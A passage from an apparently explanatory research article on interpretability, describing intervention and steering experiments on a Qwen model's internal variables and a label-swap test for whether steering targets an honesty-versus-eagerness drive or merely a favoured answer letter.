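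The reverse test is to set d to a new value and see whether later layers use it as a comparison. Shih and colleagues did this for a simpler variable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal record of the bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model computed the next state from the changed bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after similar changes in random directions. When they kept the changed bit but replaced the next move, the model's answer changed to fit the new move.

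A steering vector also worked in the first version, producing the intended next state in 64% of new cases. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the bit, so it did not simply write a new value there. The right change in the answer is therefore weak evidence that an intervention set the intended variable.

For drives, a simple version of this test is to swap the labels of the answers. A variable that compares honesty with eagerness should move the choice toward the honest answer whether that answer is labeled A or B, whereas a vector that only promotes the letter A will favor the flattering answer once that answer is labeled A. In a related experiment, Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer. The unmodified models followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not reverse, and part of it stayed attached to the original label.
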